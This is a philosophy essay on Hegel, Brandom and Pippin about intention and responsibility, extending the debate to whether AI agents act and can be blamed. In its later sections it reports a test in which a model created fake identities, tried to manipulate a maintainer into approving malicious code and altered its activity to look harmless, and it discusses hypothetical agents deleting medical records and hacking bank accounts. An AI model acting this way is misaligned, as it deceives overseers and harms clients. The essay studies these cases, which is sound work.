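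How an intention could contain what comes later needs explaining, and Brandom's first argument is about how plans become specific. I first intend to raise my hand in a minute, then in thirty seconds, and finally I raise it now. My earlier, more general description gets some of its content from the later act, as a pronoun can get its reference from a name later in the sentence. Brandom compares this with an order. A colonel tells a captain to move his troops across a river by the end of the day. If the captain can do this only by cutting down sixty trees to build a bridge, then the order includes cutting down the trees, even if the colonel does not know this is necessary.

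Brandom's second argument explains how people can be wrong about their own intentions. Suppose I say at a party that the man in the corner drinking champagne is an economist. The man I am looking at is drinking ginger ale, and another man in the corner, whom I haven't noticed, is drinking champagne. Someone who knows this can distinguish the man I meant from the man my words pick out, but I lack the information to do so. Brandom thinks the same is true of the man at the light switch. In the circumstances, turning on the light was alerting a burglar. Someone who knows about the burglar can therefore say, of that alerting, that the man intended to do it, although he would never have described his intention that way.

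On this account, later interpreters reconstruct the history of a deed as the unfolding of a norm, presenting each step as bringing out something already implicit in the original intention. A judge does something similar when she presents a series of past rulings as applications of a previously unstated principle. Before the deed, the agent has an intention, but it isn't fully definite. Afterwards, people can see the definite content as what the intention had implied all along. Brandom can therefore avoid McDowell's objection by saying that the poet's intention *became* the intention to write this poem, without having to say that it always was.

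Levine thinks Brandom includes too much. Suppose someone intends to reach the other side of a river and finds that she has to swim. Swimming carries out her intention, so she can later see it as implicit in what she set out to do. Alerting the burglar doesn't help carry out the intention to turn on a light, but merely results from turning it on. Levine argues that Hegel distinguishes consequences an agent should have foreseen from those nobody could have foreseen. If the fire at the blue house spreads to the red house next door, the arsonist can't disown the second fire, because everyone knows that fires spread, whereas the man who turned on the light had no reason to expect a burglar.

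Brandom answers that a better kind of community would share responsibility for what each member does. Its members might all take responsibility for there being burglars to alert. Levine replies that this concerns the conditions that made the event possible, and that the alerting itself is still as accidental as before. I find this convincing. A sufficiently inventive interpreter could fit almost any outcome into the history of a norm, so we need to know which outcomes belong there.

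### A different intention

The more serious objection is about self-deception. Levine's example is someone who intends to be kind but is subtly mocking, and Clara's toast is such a case. Brandom's method works when a later act makes an earlier plan more specific, as swimming does for the plan to cross the river. But mocking Martin is not a more specific way of being kind to him. If Clara's friend is right, the friend has identified a different intention from the one Clara thought she had. Levine concludes that such a person was wrong about her intention all along, and that Brandom has no way to say so.

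On Levine's account, Clara's friend interprets the toast in light of Clara's character and uses the toast to revise her view of that character. People usually detect self-deception this way, but it can go wrong. A friend who has already decided that Clara is jealous may hear mockery in whatever Clara says. The crossed-out notes are better evidence because Clara made those changes before the friend had anything to interpret.

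Levine adds that self-deception comes in degrees. Someone who believes she is being kind will mock differently from someone who knows she is mocking. Clara might have been crueller if she had admitted to herself what she was doing, so some of the kindness she thought she intended was probably real. Levine also discusses a poet who tries to write a melancholy poem about loss and produces a bitter one. The poem may express a bitterness the poet hadn't noticed, but it may also have meanings the poet never intended, because no one fully controls how feeling, skill and words combine.

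Levine doesn't reject retrospective determination. He thinks Hegel is right to look for inner intentions in outward deeds, and that Brandom has misunderstood how the two are related. He also observes that many of Pippin's examples involve self-deception, including one in which a person takes an intention to be his own when his group controlled how he formed it. Levine says Brandom escapes McDowell's objection only by leaving such cases out. But Levine's treatment of these cases also helps Laitinen, because if Clara had been wrong about her intention all along, she had that intention before her friend said anything.

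### Owning up afterwards

Clara may eventually accept what her friend said. This kind of recognition matters a great deal for Pippin, since an agent recovers a deed as her own by standing behind it afterwards. Yeomans, in *Hegel's Philosophy of Action*, argues that later endorsement cannot be the whole basis for identifying an intention, because I can endorse many things I don't do, such as other people's actions or my own digestion. There must also be some productive relation between the agent and what she does. This argument generalises his earlier complaint about the musician and the random note generator.

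The same problem arises when someone admits a fault, as in Clara's case, rather than endorsing what she did. A person who feels guilty about an awkward evening may come to believe that she was cruel when she was only tactless, especially if a confident friend tells her so. Her sincere "yes, I was mocking him" would then be false. An avowal made after the deed therefore needs as much checking as one made before it.

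Yeomans thinks people can act only if they start out somewhat mistaken about their goal. Experienced do-it-yourselfers, he notes, talk themselves into new projects with obviously unrealistic estimates of time and cost, and never judge the finished job by those estimates. If he is right, mild self-deception is a normal part of acting. Critics of retrospective determination can accept this, because they need only hold that something in the agent at the time helped to produce what she did, not that her intentions were transparent or precise.

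### Two identical toasts

These philosophers would disagree about a second speaker, Dora, who gives the same toast word for word. She doesn't envy Martin. She chose the three stories because he had often told them himself, and her notes contained no others. She couldn't have known that one of the mistakes had nearly got him fired, though everyone else in the room knew. The guests laugh just as uneasily, and on the way home her friend tells her that she was mocking Martin.

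Knowles would distinguish the two women by the purpose that motivated each, and Laitinen by the intention each had formed. Both could do so even if nobody had remarked on either toast. Yeomans would ask what led to the choice of stories. Levine would say that Clara intended to mock Martin all along, while Dora humiliated him by accident and couldn't have foreseen it. Pippin can also make this distinction, because he allows that people who don't know what their conduct means to others may really have intended something else.

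Brandom has the most difficulty with this case. Both women acted with kindness as their purpose, and both humiliated Martin in front of his colleagues. Since Brandom extends an intention to everything in the finished deed, he seems committed to saying that both intended the humiliation, in the sense in which the man at the switch intended to alert the burglar. He could reply that later interpreters will tell a different story about Clara, because her crossed-out notes are part of the history they reconstruct. That is true, but the notes make the story more accurate only because they show what Clara was doing before she stood up to speak.

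The comparison is also evidence against the content reading. If the deed and its uptake together fixed what someone intended, Clara and Dora would have had the same intention, since they said the same words and their listeners responded in the same way. Pippin could count everything else each woman did, such as Clara's editing, as part of the deed. But then much of what fixed Clara's intention would have happened before anyone responded.

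A defender of Pippin might object that the example simply stipulates Clara's envy. Without the stipulation, he might ask, what makes it true that she was mocking Martin, apart from what she does and would do? Perhaps nothing does, and her intention consists in how she chose the stories and what she would have chosen if someone else had been promoted. But the guests and her friend play no part in that account. It keeps Pippin's idea that intentions are not hidden causes but gives up the idea that other people's responses help to fix them, at least when the agent has already made up her mind.

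## Whose interpretation counts

Dora's friend misjudged her toast, and she had an unpleasant walk home. The stakes are higher when officials of an unjust state interpret a deed. Pippin himself imagines an apartheid state in which the "socially authoritative view" of some deed is that it was a terrorist act, while many people regard it as legitimate resistance. Since he thinks an agent's success depends on others seeing her deed as she does, he has to explain why the state's view doesn't settle which it was.

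Suppose Thandi blows up an electricity pylon in South Africa in 1962. She picks one far from any house and sets the charge for three in the morning. She says she was trying to force the government to give black South Africans the vote. The prosecutor says she was trying to terrify white families and didn't care who died. The court believes him, and she is hanged in 1964.

The two sides could agree on everything she was trying to do and still disagree about the word "terrorism", because only one of them thinks the government deserved to be attacked. But they also disagree about whether she was willing to kill people, which is a question about her intention. She can't settle that question by insisting on her own account, since, as Brownlee says in his review, the agent's own stance on her action is "by no means authoritative" for Pippin.

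### Pippin's two answers

Pippin first answers that other people's interpretations have this authority only under *mutual recognition*, a relation in which each party treats the other as a free agent whose judgement counts. Hegel illustrates its absence with a master who has forced a servant to acknowledge him. Ingram (2010), in *Recognition Within the Limits of Reason*, explains that nobody can compel recognition, and that the servant's acknowledgement cannot affirm the master's freedom because the master regards the servant as little more than an object. Pippin says his account presupposes people who have got beyond such relations. Thandi's judges don't treat her as someone whose judgement counts, so their verdict lacks the authority that uptake would otherwise have.

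His second answer is that unjust practices eventually break down. People in unequal positions end up with commitments they cannot reconcile, and the principles behind the practice lose their authority. One of Pippin's examples is Sophocles' Antigone, whose duty to her family conflicts with the king's law. As Ingram reads the conflict, neither side can give a reason that the other could accept. Pippin says that each answer would need at least a book, and he doesn't defend either here.

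The first answer helps Thandi because it denies that the court's interpretation is final, but it doesn't establish whose interpretation should be. Her comrades recognise her as an equal, but conspirators who admire one another can be badly wrong about one another's motives. O'Connor (2011), in *Concrete Freedom and Other Problems*, finds Pippin's example strange because much of the world supported the resistance to apartheid and distinguished it from terrorism. The state's view was authoritative only if "society" means the white minority. That is a fair point about South Africa, but a dissident elsewhere may have the same intention as Thandi and no supporters abroad.

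The second answer comes too late for Thandi, since apartheid lasted until the 1990s. It would be inadequate even if she had lived to see the end. Suppose by then nearly everyone agrees that she wanted the vote and took care not to kill anyone. Either this was already true in 1962, when nobody in authority accepted it, or it became true later. Pippin can't say it became true later, because he denies that later interpreters create an agent's intention. So the collapse of apartheid might explain how people came to understand Thandi, but her intention can't have depended on it.

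O'Connor's main objection is that Pippin makes dissenters' intentions depend on the assent of the people they oppose. If those people refuse to attribute to a reformer the intention of changing an institution, she may have to accept that she has no such intention. It also becomes hard to see how reform could be legitimate, since every reformer starts with an intention that her society doesn't yet accept. O'Connor overstates Pippin's commitment. He quotes a condition on successfully *executing* an intention but treats it as a condition on *having* one. Pippin's woman with the raised hand had an intention even though nobody around her recognised it.

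Even as a condition on success, though, the requirement doesn't fit Thandi well. She meant to cut off the power, and the lights went out whatever the prosecutor thought of her. She may also have meant to protest publicly, and other people's understanding matters more to that aim. If the newspapers report the explosion as an accident, she has failed to protest, just as the woman in the meeting failed to signal.

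### What people in fact make of a deed

When Pippin says that others must attribute an intention to the agent, he might mean *actual uptake*, which is what people make of a deed, or *idealised uptake*, which is what well-informed and fairly placed interpreters would make of it. In one passage of *Hegel's Practical Philosophy*, he says the agent hasn't succeeded if others "cannot ascribe" the intention to her, while in a passage that O'Connor quotes, she hasn't succeeded unless they do ascribe it. If Thandi's judges could have understood her but refused to, she passes the test in the first passage but fails the one in the second.

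Other remarks by Pippin suggest that the interpretation people actually give a deed is the one that counts. *Hegel and the Philosophy of Food* (2009), a review of the book, quotes his claim that there is nothing more to being a rational norm than "being taken to be one" and having effective authority in a society. Pippin also says that different societies establish the status of being an agent in different ways, and that there is no fact about it that they could get wrong. His appeal to mutual recognition counts against this view, since it sets a standard that the people who judge a deed may fail to meet.

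If actual uptake fixed what people intended, their intentions would depend on other people's prejudices. Suppose two customers, one black and one white, each put a pair of gloves in a coat pocket while looking for a wallet. The shopkeeper and everyone else in the shop take the black man for a thief and the white man for absent-minded. If their uptake settled the matter, the black man would have intended to steal and the white man would not, although they did the same thing for the same reason. Pippin would surely reject this, and his condition of mutual recognition gives him grounds for doing so.

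Removing racial prejudice would not be enough, because people's judgements about intention also vary with whether they think an effect is good or bad. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The second story is the same except that the programme *helps* the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

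Of the people who read the first story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reuses the experiment to test whether AI agents can stand in for human participants, reports 39 people in each group, so the percentages represent about 32 and 9 people.

Knobe tried a military version on 42 more people. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends a squad to the top, knowing that this will move the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire or, in the other version, out of it. In the first version, 77% said he intentionally put the soldiers in danger, while in the second, 30% said he intentionally took them out of it. Over both experiments, participants gave the harmful agents 4.8 out of 6 for blame on average and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise. The more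 praise or blame they gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional.

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about why this happens. *The Knobe Effect* divides the explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't. If the concept is partly moral, the participants may have made no mistake. But they may have called the harm intentional only because denying it would have sounded like excusing the chairman. Lymer and Blomberg (2019), in *Experimental Philosophy, Ethnomethodology, and Intentional Action*, point out that Knobe interprets his results through an abstract summary of the case that differs significantly from the story people read. For example, the summary omits the vice-president's wording, which presents the harm as a drawback ("but it will also harm") and the help as a bonus ("and it will also help"). Brushing aside a warning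 reveals something about the chairman's character that shrugging at a bonus does not, so some of the asymmetry may be a reasonable response to that evidence.

None of these explanations suggests that the two chairmen were after different things. Both wanted profit, and neither would have changed the programme for the sake of the environment. Some philosophers, including Michael Bratman, accept that a person can bring about a side effect intentionally. But a side effect is by definition something the agent wasn't aiming at, so we can't learn his aim by calling it intentional. Knobe himself says that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal" on whether side effects are intentional.

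### Judgements about machines

People also attribute intentions where there are none, so actual uptake is not enough to establish that an intention exists. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving triangles and circles, and the viewers described a scene of pursuit, conflict and escape. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss this experiment in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, together with the early chatbot ELIZA, whose users credited it with understanding based on rather superficial cues in its replies. They argue that a fluent language model invites such attributions more strongly, because people normally take language to express someone's beliefs and intentions.

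Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people judge a robot differently from a human or a company. Each of 513 participants read one version of a story about Jarvis, who uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season leaves many people ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is harmed.

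Stuart and Kneer expected participants to judge the human most harshly and the robot least harshly, but they found no significant overall difference between the three in how *wrong* participants thought the action was. What Jarvis knew mattered much more, accounting for about 19% of the variation in the ratings once other factors were set aside. Whether anyone fell ill accounted for about 2%. This is somewhat reassuring about actual uptake, since Jarvis's knowledge influenced people's judgements much more than the weather did. But a person can think it wrong for a robot to spread poison without supposing that the robot intended anything.

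In a more recent experiment, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who asks an AI system to make money. The system itself chooses to do this by hacking into bank accounts. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45. They also rated the AI as more of a cause of the losses (80.4 against 42.2) and better able to foresee them. When participants explained their ratings, 20% mentioned the system's autonomy.

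Whether participants were right to blame the system more than the user is a question about responsibility. The experiment provides limited evidence about intention because it measured judgements of cause, blame and foresight, but not of what the system intended. It also had no version in which the system did something helpful. It therefore can't show whether the pattern in Knobe's results extends to AI agents. It does show that people who read such a story are ready to blame the system itself, and in Knobe's experiments blame and judgements of intention went together.

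Using language models as judges wouldn't avoid the problem. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning, a further stage of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rated good and bad side effects as about equally intentional. After fine-tuning, all the models showed a stronger asymmetry in the same direction as the study's human participants, who gave bad side effects an average intentionality rating of 7.62 and good ones 4.47. A company that asked a fine-tuned model what its storage agent had intended might therefore get an answer with much the same bias as a human investigator's.

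Suppose two companies run exact copies of the storage agent, each with instructions to cut the bill. The first copy receives a message that deleting the files will slow down the client's searches, and the second receives a message that deleting them will speed the searches up. Both delete the files to save money, and would have done so whichever message they had received. If investigators responded as Knobe's participants did, most would say that the first copy slowed the client down intentionally, and few would say that the second helped intentionally. This is only a prediction, because it extends Knobe's result from a human chairman to a machine. But if it is correct and actual uptake fixes intention, then the badness of a side effect changes what a system intended, even though both copies did the same thing for the same purpose. Attributing intentions this way would also mislead the companies,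 because the second copy was no more responsive to the client's interests than the first and is just as likely to do damage next time.

### What ideal interpreters would say

A defender of Pippin can reply that the investigators are not interpreting well. *Hegel's theory of moral action* attributes such a view to Hegel, on which acts communicate an agent's intention to an "ideal other" who can read it from them. Ingram reaches a similar position through Brandom and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Anyone who claims that something is true implies that argument could persuade everyone of it. But no real discussion includes everyone or lasts long enough to hear every argument, so Habermas describes an ideal one, unlimited in time, in which all can take part freely and as equals. Ingram concludes that recognition is both a fact and an ideal. The people around us recognise us to some extent,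 but never so fully that the question of what we did can't be reopened.

Ingram thinks a dissident can use this. Modern societies, unlike Antigone's, have institutions that encourage people to question their customs. For example, people who appeal to human rights are expected to give reasons that any human being might accept. Thandi could have told her judges in 1964 that they would agree with her if they listened to her as they listened to one another. This is more useful to her than either of Pippin's answers because she would not have needed to wait for anyone to agree.

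It is less clear how the agreement of ideal interpreters would relate to her intention. Perhaps they would agree because they were well placed to find out what she had intended in 1962. In that case their agreement is only evidence of her intention, and we are back to the knowledge reading. Alternatively, having an intention might consist in being someone to whom such interpreters would ascribe it. Philosophers call this view *interpretivism*, and its best-known defenders are Davidson and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett.

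Davidson thought that an interpreter has to work out what a person believes, wants and means all at once, from what she says and does in different circumstances. The interpreter has to start by assuming that the person is largely consistent and mostly right about obvious things. In Davidson's view, whatever a fully informed interpreter could learn this way is all there is to learn. Dennett puts more weight on prediction. As Freire and colleagues explain, he thinks the best way to predict and explain some systems is to take the *intentional stance*, which means treating them as if they had beliefs, desires and goals. For Dennett, a system we can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing further to find out about whether it really has them.

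Interpretivism gives Thandi a better defence than a change in public opinion would. The prosecutor's interpretation implies that she would have been just as willing to blow up a pylon next to a row of houses, while hers implies that she would have refused. A fair investigator could have looked for evidence in 1962, such as a map on which she had crossed out every pylon near a village. The number of people who agreed with the prosecutor would have made no difference. The view also gives sensible answers about the earlier cases. An ideal interpreter would have seen both Clara's and Dora's notes, so could have told the women apart. If the wife's remark at dinner made equally good sense as a joke and as a complaint, there was no fact yet about which it was.

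This version keeps part of Pippin's social account, since interpreters still have to know a society's practices, such as what a raised hand means there. But nobody needs to respond to the deed afterwards. Thandi would have had the same intention if no one had ever learned who blew up the pylon. Pippin calls the reception of a deed a "constitutive element" of it and thinks this reception helps determine what the agent's intention turned out to be. He can't keep that claim if the intention depends only on how hypothetical interpreters would read the deed. Interpretivism also doesn't support his rejection of causes, since Davidson combined it with the view that reasons cause actions.

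The idealised version also needs an account of who counts as a fair interpreter. Thandi's judges no doubt thought they were fair. If "fair" only means likely to get the intention right, the account is circular, because it defines intentions by reference to people who are good at detecting them. Dennett's emphasis on prediction partly avoids this, since people can check a prediction without first agreeing about who is fair. But prejudiced people often think their predictions come true, because they never examine the cases that would prove them wrong, as when a shopkeeper stops only black customers and so catches only black thieves.

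Interpretivism also has much weaker requirements for having intentions than Pippin's account does. If the best way to predict the storage agent is to treat it as trying to lower the bill, Dennett would say that it is trying to do so. Freire and colleagues accept that such descriptions can be useful, but treat it as a separate question whether an AI system has intentions in any stronger sense. Pippin would require the system to be able to take part in mutual recognition with the people who interpret it, however well they could predict its behavior.

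## Whether an AI system can be the agent of a deed

On Pippin's reading, Hegel treats being an agent as a status that people achieve through mutual recognition, like being a citizen or a professor, and not as a question about what kind of thing someone is. Pippin therefore thinks there is no further fact about agency that a community could get wrong. A company could treat its storage agent as a colleague by giving it a job title, asking for its reasons at meetings and reprimanding it for deleting the medical records. Most people would say that none of this could turn a program into an agent if it wasn't one already, but the matter is less simple on Pippin's view.

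### Agency as a social status

In *Not Non-Metaphysical, but just as much Metaphysical*, Edgar Maraguat (2021) compares agents to land surveyors. Anyone can have an opinion about where a field ends, but only a recognised surveyor can fix the boundary. Similarly, a person whom nobody recognises as an agent can say "I'll be there, I promise", but he cannot break his word, since nobody counts what he said as a promise. This is plausible for promising, which exists only within a social practice, but less so for digging a hole or deleting a file.

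For Pippin, the status depends on institutional recognition, not on opinion. He once wrote that someone is a philosophy professor only by "being taken to be one", but in *Reason in Action. A Response to McDowell on Hegel* (2018) he calls the phrase misleading, because recognition is not a psychological exchange between individuals. A manager would therefore not make the storage agent an agent by reprimanding it. There would have to be settled practices in which people gave weight to what it said.

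Pippin also allows that a community can establish the status badly, for instance by attributing it inconsistently. A slaveholding society might punish slaves for their choices while denying that they can choose, and Pippin could criticise it for this. But a society that consistently treated its slaves as tools would escape this criticism, even though the slaves would still be people who could weigh reasons. It is hard to describe that society without saying it got something wrong.

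### McDowell's objection

According to Maraguat, McDowell finds it absurd to treat recognition as both necessary and sufficient for being an agent. If a catastrophe killed every competent speaker of English except one woman, and she went on writing, her sentences would still mean something and could still contain grammatical mistakes, although nobody would ever read them. McDowell concludes that a status of this kind depends only on the possibility of recognition.

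The example shows that actual recognition isn't necessary. It is even easier to doubt that recognition is sufficient. A driving licence makes someone a licensed driver, but it doesn't enable him to steer. Similarly, nobody becomes able to respond to reasons merely because others treat him as if he could.

Maraguat replies that Pippin can accept the point about possible recognition. He also draws attention to Pippin's view that our nature is transformed as we come to hold ourselves and others to norms through education, ritual and sanctions, which Pippin's talk of social constructs tends to hide. In an essay on the philosopher Axel Honneth, Pippin (2014) compares the capacity for agency to the capacity for language, which is a capacity for a particular kind of social interaction. Parents who ask a three-year-old why she hit her brother treat her as able to give reasons slightly before she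 is, and this is partly how she learns to give them. Recognition therefore helps to make her an agent by changing what she is able to do.

This is a good reply, but it weakens the claim that there is no fact for a community to get wrong. If the training has to succeed, people can be mistaken about whether it has succeeded with a particular child or machine. Pippin can still claim that there is no such fact about the standards themselves. He doubts, for example, that people who came to favour a gender-neutral division of labour had learned to see reasons that were there all along, because someone would then have to explain what had kept them from seeing those reasons for so long. He may be right about that, but investigators still have to find out whether the storage agent can respond to a reason, and the company can't settle it by decree.

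### What an agent has to be able to do

On Pippin's account, an agent must be able to do at least five things:

- act on reasons that it can weigh against one another;
- avow a resolve, in the way Anna pledged to help her friend move;
- answer people who challenge what it does;
- own or disown its deed afterwards;
- recognise others as agents, and be recognised by them.

Current AI agents do some of the weighing. Before deleting anything, the storage agent might write that the files are large, that the client may need them and that an archive would be nearly as cheap, and then move them to the archive. But Pippin distinguishes acting purposively, as animals do, from acting for a purpose that one affirms. An agent must be able to "stand above" the considerations that incline it one way or the other. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a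 test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic had not yet released, researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. The test showed that the system was good at finding means to its goal, but not whether it could have weighed the goal itself and given it up. Testers would learn more about that by offering it a good reason to stop. They would also need to know whether the considerations a model writes down are the ones that affect what it does.

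An avowal is harder to find. Suppose the storage agent writes at the start of the night that it will back up every file before deleting it. Each step of the run receives the earlier text, so this sentence can guide the later steps and function somewhat like a resolve within the run. Anna's pledge does more, because on Saturday she will remember it and her friend can hold her to it. Next week's run of the storage agent will have no access to the sentence unless somebody has saved it. If the files have no backups in the morning, the manager will probably report a fault rather than a broken promise. In that sense the system is like Maraguat's unrecognised speaker.

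Pippin thinks a reason is something an agent stands behind and doesn't merely cite. A chatbot can keep answering "why?" indefinitely, but if its answer changes whenever the questioner sounds displeased, it isn't standing behind any of its answers. Fourie reports that Mythos 5, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to appear harmless. The system did alter the activity, but "to appear harmless" is an interpretation of why. If that interpretation is right, the system was adjusting its conduct to how others would understand it, which Pippin regards as part of agency. A burglar who wipes away his fingerprints does the same, and he is still an agent even though he isn't answering for the burglary.

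People sometimes justify an action by naming a role. In a comment published by the National Humanities Center, Pippin (2010) gives the examples "Because I am her father" and "Because I am a citizen", and thinks such answers are often perfectly appropriate. The storage agent could say "Because I am the storage assistant". But a father can also argue about what fathers owe their daughters, and may refuse to do what his relatives expect of him. If the storage agent's role consists only of the company's written instructions, the agent has no basis for a similar refusal.

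The morning after the deletion, someone shows the storage agent the record of commands, and it apologises and says it should have checked for other copies. This looks like owning the deed, but the agent may know no more about the night than anyone else who reads the record. Clara's admission that she had mocked Martin was worth something because she could compare it with what she remembered, and because she might behave better at the next party. Investigators could test the agent by showing it the record of a deletion that another program carried out. If it apologises for that one too, its apology is not evidence of who did what. The apology also won't change what happens next time unless someone saves a note, rewrites the instructions or trains the model further.

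Recognition has to be mutual. O'Connor quotes Pippin's statement that freedom involves "a certain sort of self-relation and a certain sort of relation to others". Participants in experiments readily blame AI systems, but people can blame a system without treating its judgement as one that counts. Mythos 5, for its part, sought a person's approval by fraud, which shows little respect for that person's judgement. A more obedient system might always accept its developers' verdict on what it had done, but because they can train it until it does, its agreement would be worth about as much as the servant's forced acknowledgement of his master. A more capable system, even one that weighed reasons very well, would face the same obstacle, because its developers would still have this power over it.

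### Partial agents

In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby propose the term "minimal agency" for artificial systems that are more than tools but less than full agents. They argue against Davidson's view that having any beliefs at all requires a large, coherent system of them, since infants take part in shared activities long before they could meet his conditions. They also argue against John Searle's view that only biological creatures have genuine intentions, since biology may be only one way of realising agency. On their view, a person and a machine can act together as unequal partners, with unequal moral responsibility for the result.

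Strasser and Wilby wrote before today's AI agents existed, and they assumed that a machine acts rationally only within the domain its designers built it for. That limit is less clear for a general-purpose agent that can both write software and negotiate by email. Their idea of partial agency is still useful, and Pippin could accept it, since he also writes of greater and lesser agency. The storage agent differs from a child, however, because the three-year-old whose parents ask her for reasons is the same person who later becomes able to give them, while users' complaints to the agent may affect only the training of a later model.

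### Agents that nobody has to recognise

Other philosophers define agency in ways that require no recognition. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for free will:

1. *Intentional agency*: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities*: there are different courses of action it could take.
3. *Causal control*: its beliefs and desires are the causes that make the difference to what it does.

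List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to view an AI system as meeting his conditions. He doesn't require its algorithms to be indeterministic or its behaviour to be unpredictable. He also doesn't rule out computers because their parts are mindless, since he agrees with Dennett that human cells are mindless too. List starts from Dennett's intentional stance but reinterprets it, because he thinks many people will object that it makes agency depend on the observer. He also requires alternative possibilities, which Dennett in some of his work does not. When Martin Luther reportedly said that he could "do no other", Dennett took him to have acted freely without an alternative. List thinks Luther had an alternative and refused it because of his values.

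List doesn't claim to settle whether any current system qualifies, but his conditions suggest what to look for in the storage agent. The agent would need something that works as a belief that the records are duplicates and something that works as a desire for a lower bill. It must have been able to archive the records instead, and it must be true that it would have acted differently if it had classified them as the only copies. Investigators could look for all of this without asking whether anybody recognises the system. But they would be looking for causes, and Pippin thinks that is the wrong way to explain action.

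Pippin could reply that List has described a creature that acts purposively, as animals do, but not one that can justify itself to others. On Pippin's reading, as Brownlee explains, free acts are distinguished by the reasons that could justify them. The reply shows that List's conditions leave out something valuable, but not that a system which meets them lacks intentions. A system could meet all three conditions and have an aim that matters greatly to the client, even if it could never argue about whether the aim was good.

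Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, go further than List and argue that an AI system can deserve a kind of blame. If someone steps on your foot to hurt you, you can fairly judge her cruel, but not if she was pushed. The deliberate act expresses her *quality of will*, the good or ill will she acts with. Altehenger and colleagues hold that expressing ill will is enough for one kind of blameworthiness, namely deserving a negative moral judgement. Being blameworthy in this sense doesn't imply that the agent deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation.

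Altehenger and colleagues first consider a human taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. On a dark, narrow lane he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive round him, stopping would take time, and nobody is watching, so he drives over him. Travis doesn't hate the man, but his conduct expresses a lack of good will. Altehenger and colleagues argue that the conduct of some AI systems can express the same lack. They also think blaming a system can be useful because it shows other people which conduct we reject. But they accept that usefulness doesn't make blame fitting, so they also have to show that the system is blameworthy.

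The storage agent would resemble Travis if it had registered that the client needed the records and deleted them because only the bill mattered to it. If it had misclassified them as duplicates, the deletion would express no such indifference. Altehenger and colleagues can hold that indifference could be blameworthy in an AI system but not in a flood that drowns people, because they build their account on a theory of blame in terms of desire, and a flood has no desires that its behaviour could express. The agent's blameworthiness then depends on whether it really has desires, and on which ones. If it does, its deed can express its will in roughly the way Taylor and Pippin describe, although nobody else has to interpret the deed or respond to it.

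### Which thing acted

"The storage agent" may not be a single thing, because the company can run many copies of the same model at once. Each copy has its own instructions and its own record of what it has done. Several copies can share a task, and the company operates all of them. Fourie writes that the systems' unauthorised actions in recent security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have not been ascribed to any particular agent, whether the company as a whole or the developers who set up the tests.

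The running copy is the most natural candidate, because it chose the files and issued the commands, and if anything planned to clear out duplicates that night, it did. But its run ended before anyone asked about the records. An engineer could restart it from the saved record and question it, and the restarted copy would have at least as much to go on as someone rereading her own diary. But the engineer could also restart it twice. One restarted copy might stand by the deletion while the other called it a terrible mistake, and both would have an equal claim to speak for the copy that did it. This can't happen with Clara, who can change her mind about her toast but is only ever one person.

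The model itself lasts longer. If the storage agent tends to ignore whether anyone needs a file, that tendency probably comes in large part from the model and could show up in every copy, so the model is the right thing to correct. But it is odd to hold the model answerable for this particular deletion, since other copies of it were translating letters that night and had nothing to do with the deletion. A copy that now says "I tend to be careless with files" might be describing the model correctly, but that isn't the same as taking responsibility for deleting this client's records.

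Sometimes no single copy has the whole plan. One might list the large files, another mark some of them as duplicates, and a third delete whatever is marked. List, as Fourie explains, holds that suitably organised groups of people, such as courts and firms, can be agents in their own right. The three copies that divided up the work are closer to a group agent than a hundred copies that separately make the same mistake, which are not organised at all. The case is stronger if the three could check and reverse one another's decisions. The group could own the deletion only while it kept a common record and some way of answering for all three, so it could no longer do so if the company shut the copies down at the end of the task.

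Companies do last, and they already have the kind of institutional standing that Pippin describes. A company can apologise to the client and keep its promise to change how it stores records. Peter French argued that a corporation's rules and chain of command turn its members' separate acts into decisions of its own. Fourie contrasts this with Manuel Velasquez's objection that intentions literally belong only to the people inside the company, and that we speak only as if corporate intentions existed. The disagreement hardly matters in the storage case, because no employee and no company procedure decided to delete medical records. The company decided to cut its bill and to let a system choose how. Whatever its legal liability, it can own that decision in Pippin's full sense by explaining it and either standing behind it or admitting that it was reckless. It can also answer for the deletion.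 But to explain why these particular files were deleted, the company has to consult the record of a copy of the system that is no longer running.

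## Assigning responsibility for what an AI system did

A company that apologises for the deleted medical records might reasonably ask why it should accept responsibility for the deletion, when the employee who asked for a smaller storage bill had no idea that the agent would touch the records. Hegel discusses people in her position in §§115–120 of the *Philosophy of Right* and asks how far others may hold someone responsible for what she brings about.

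### From deed to action

Hegel starts with the deed. People act in circumstances they didn't create, and in §115 he holds a person's will responsible for whatever it changes in those circumstances. This doesn't yet make the person blameworthy. Battistoni points out in *Beyond Causality* that in Hegel's day the German word *Schuld* could mean a cause, a debt or negligence as well as responsibility. In *Hegel on Purpose*, Laitinen and Sandis give the example of someone who drops a vase while trying to open a window. Dropping it is her deed, although she didn't intend to do it.

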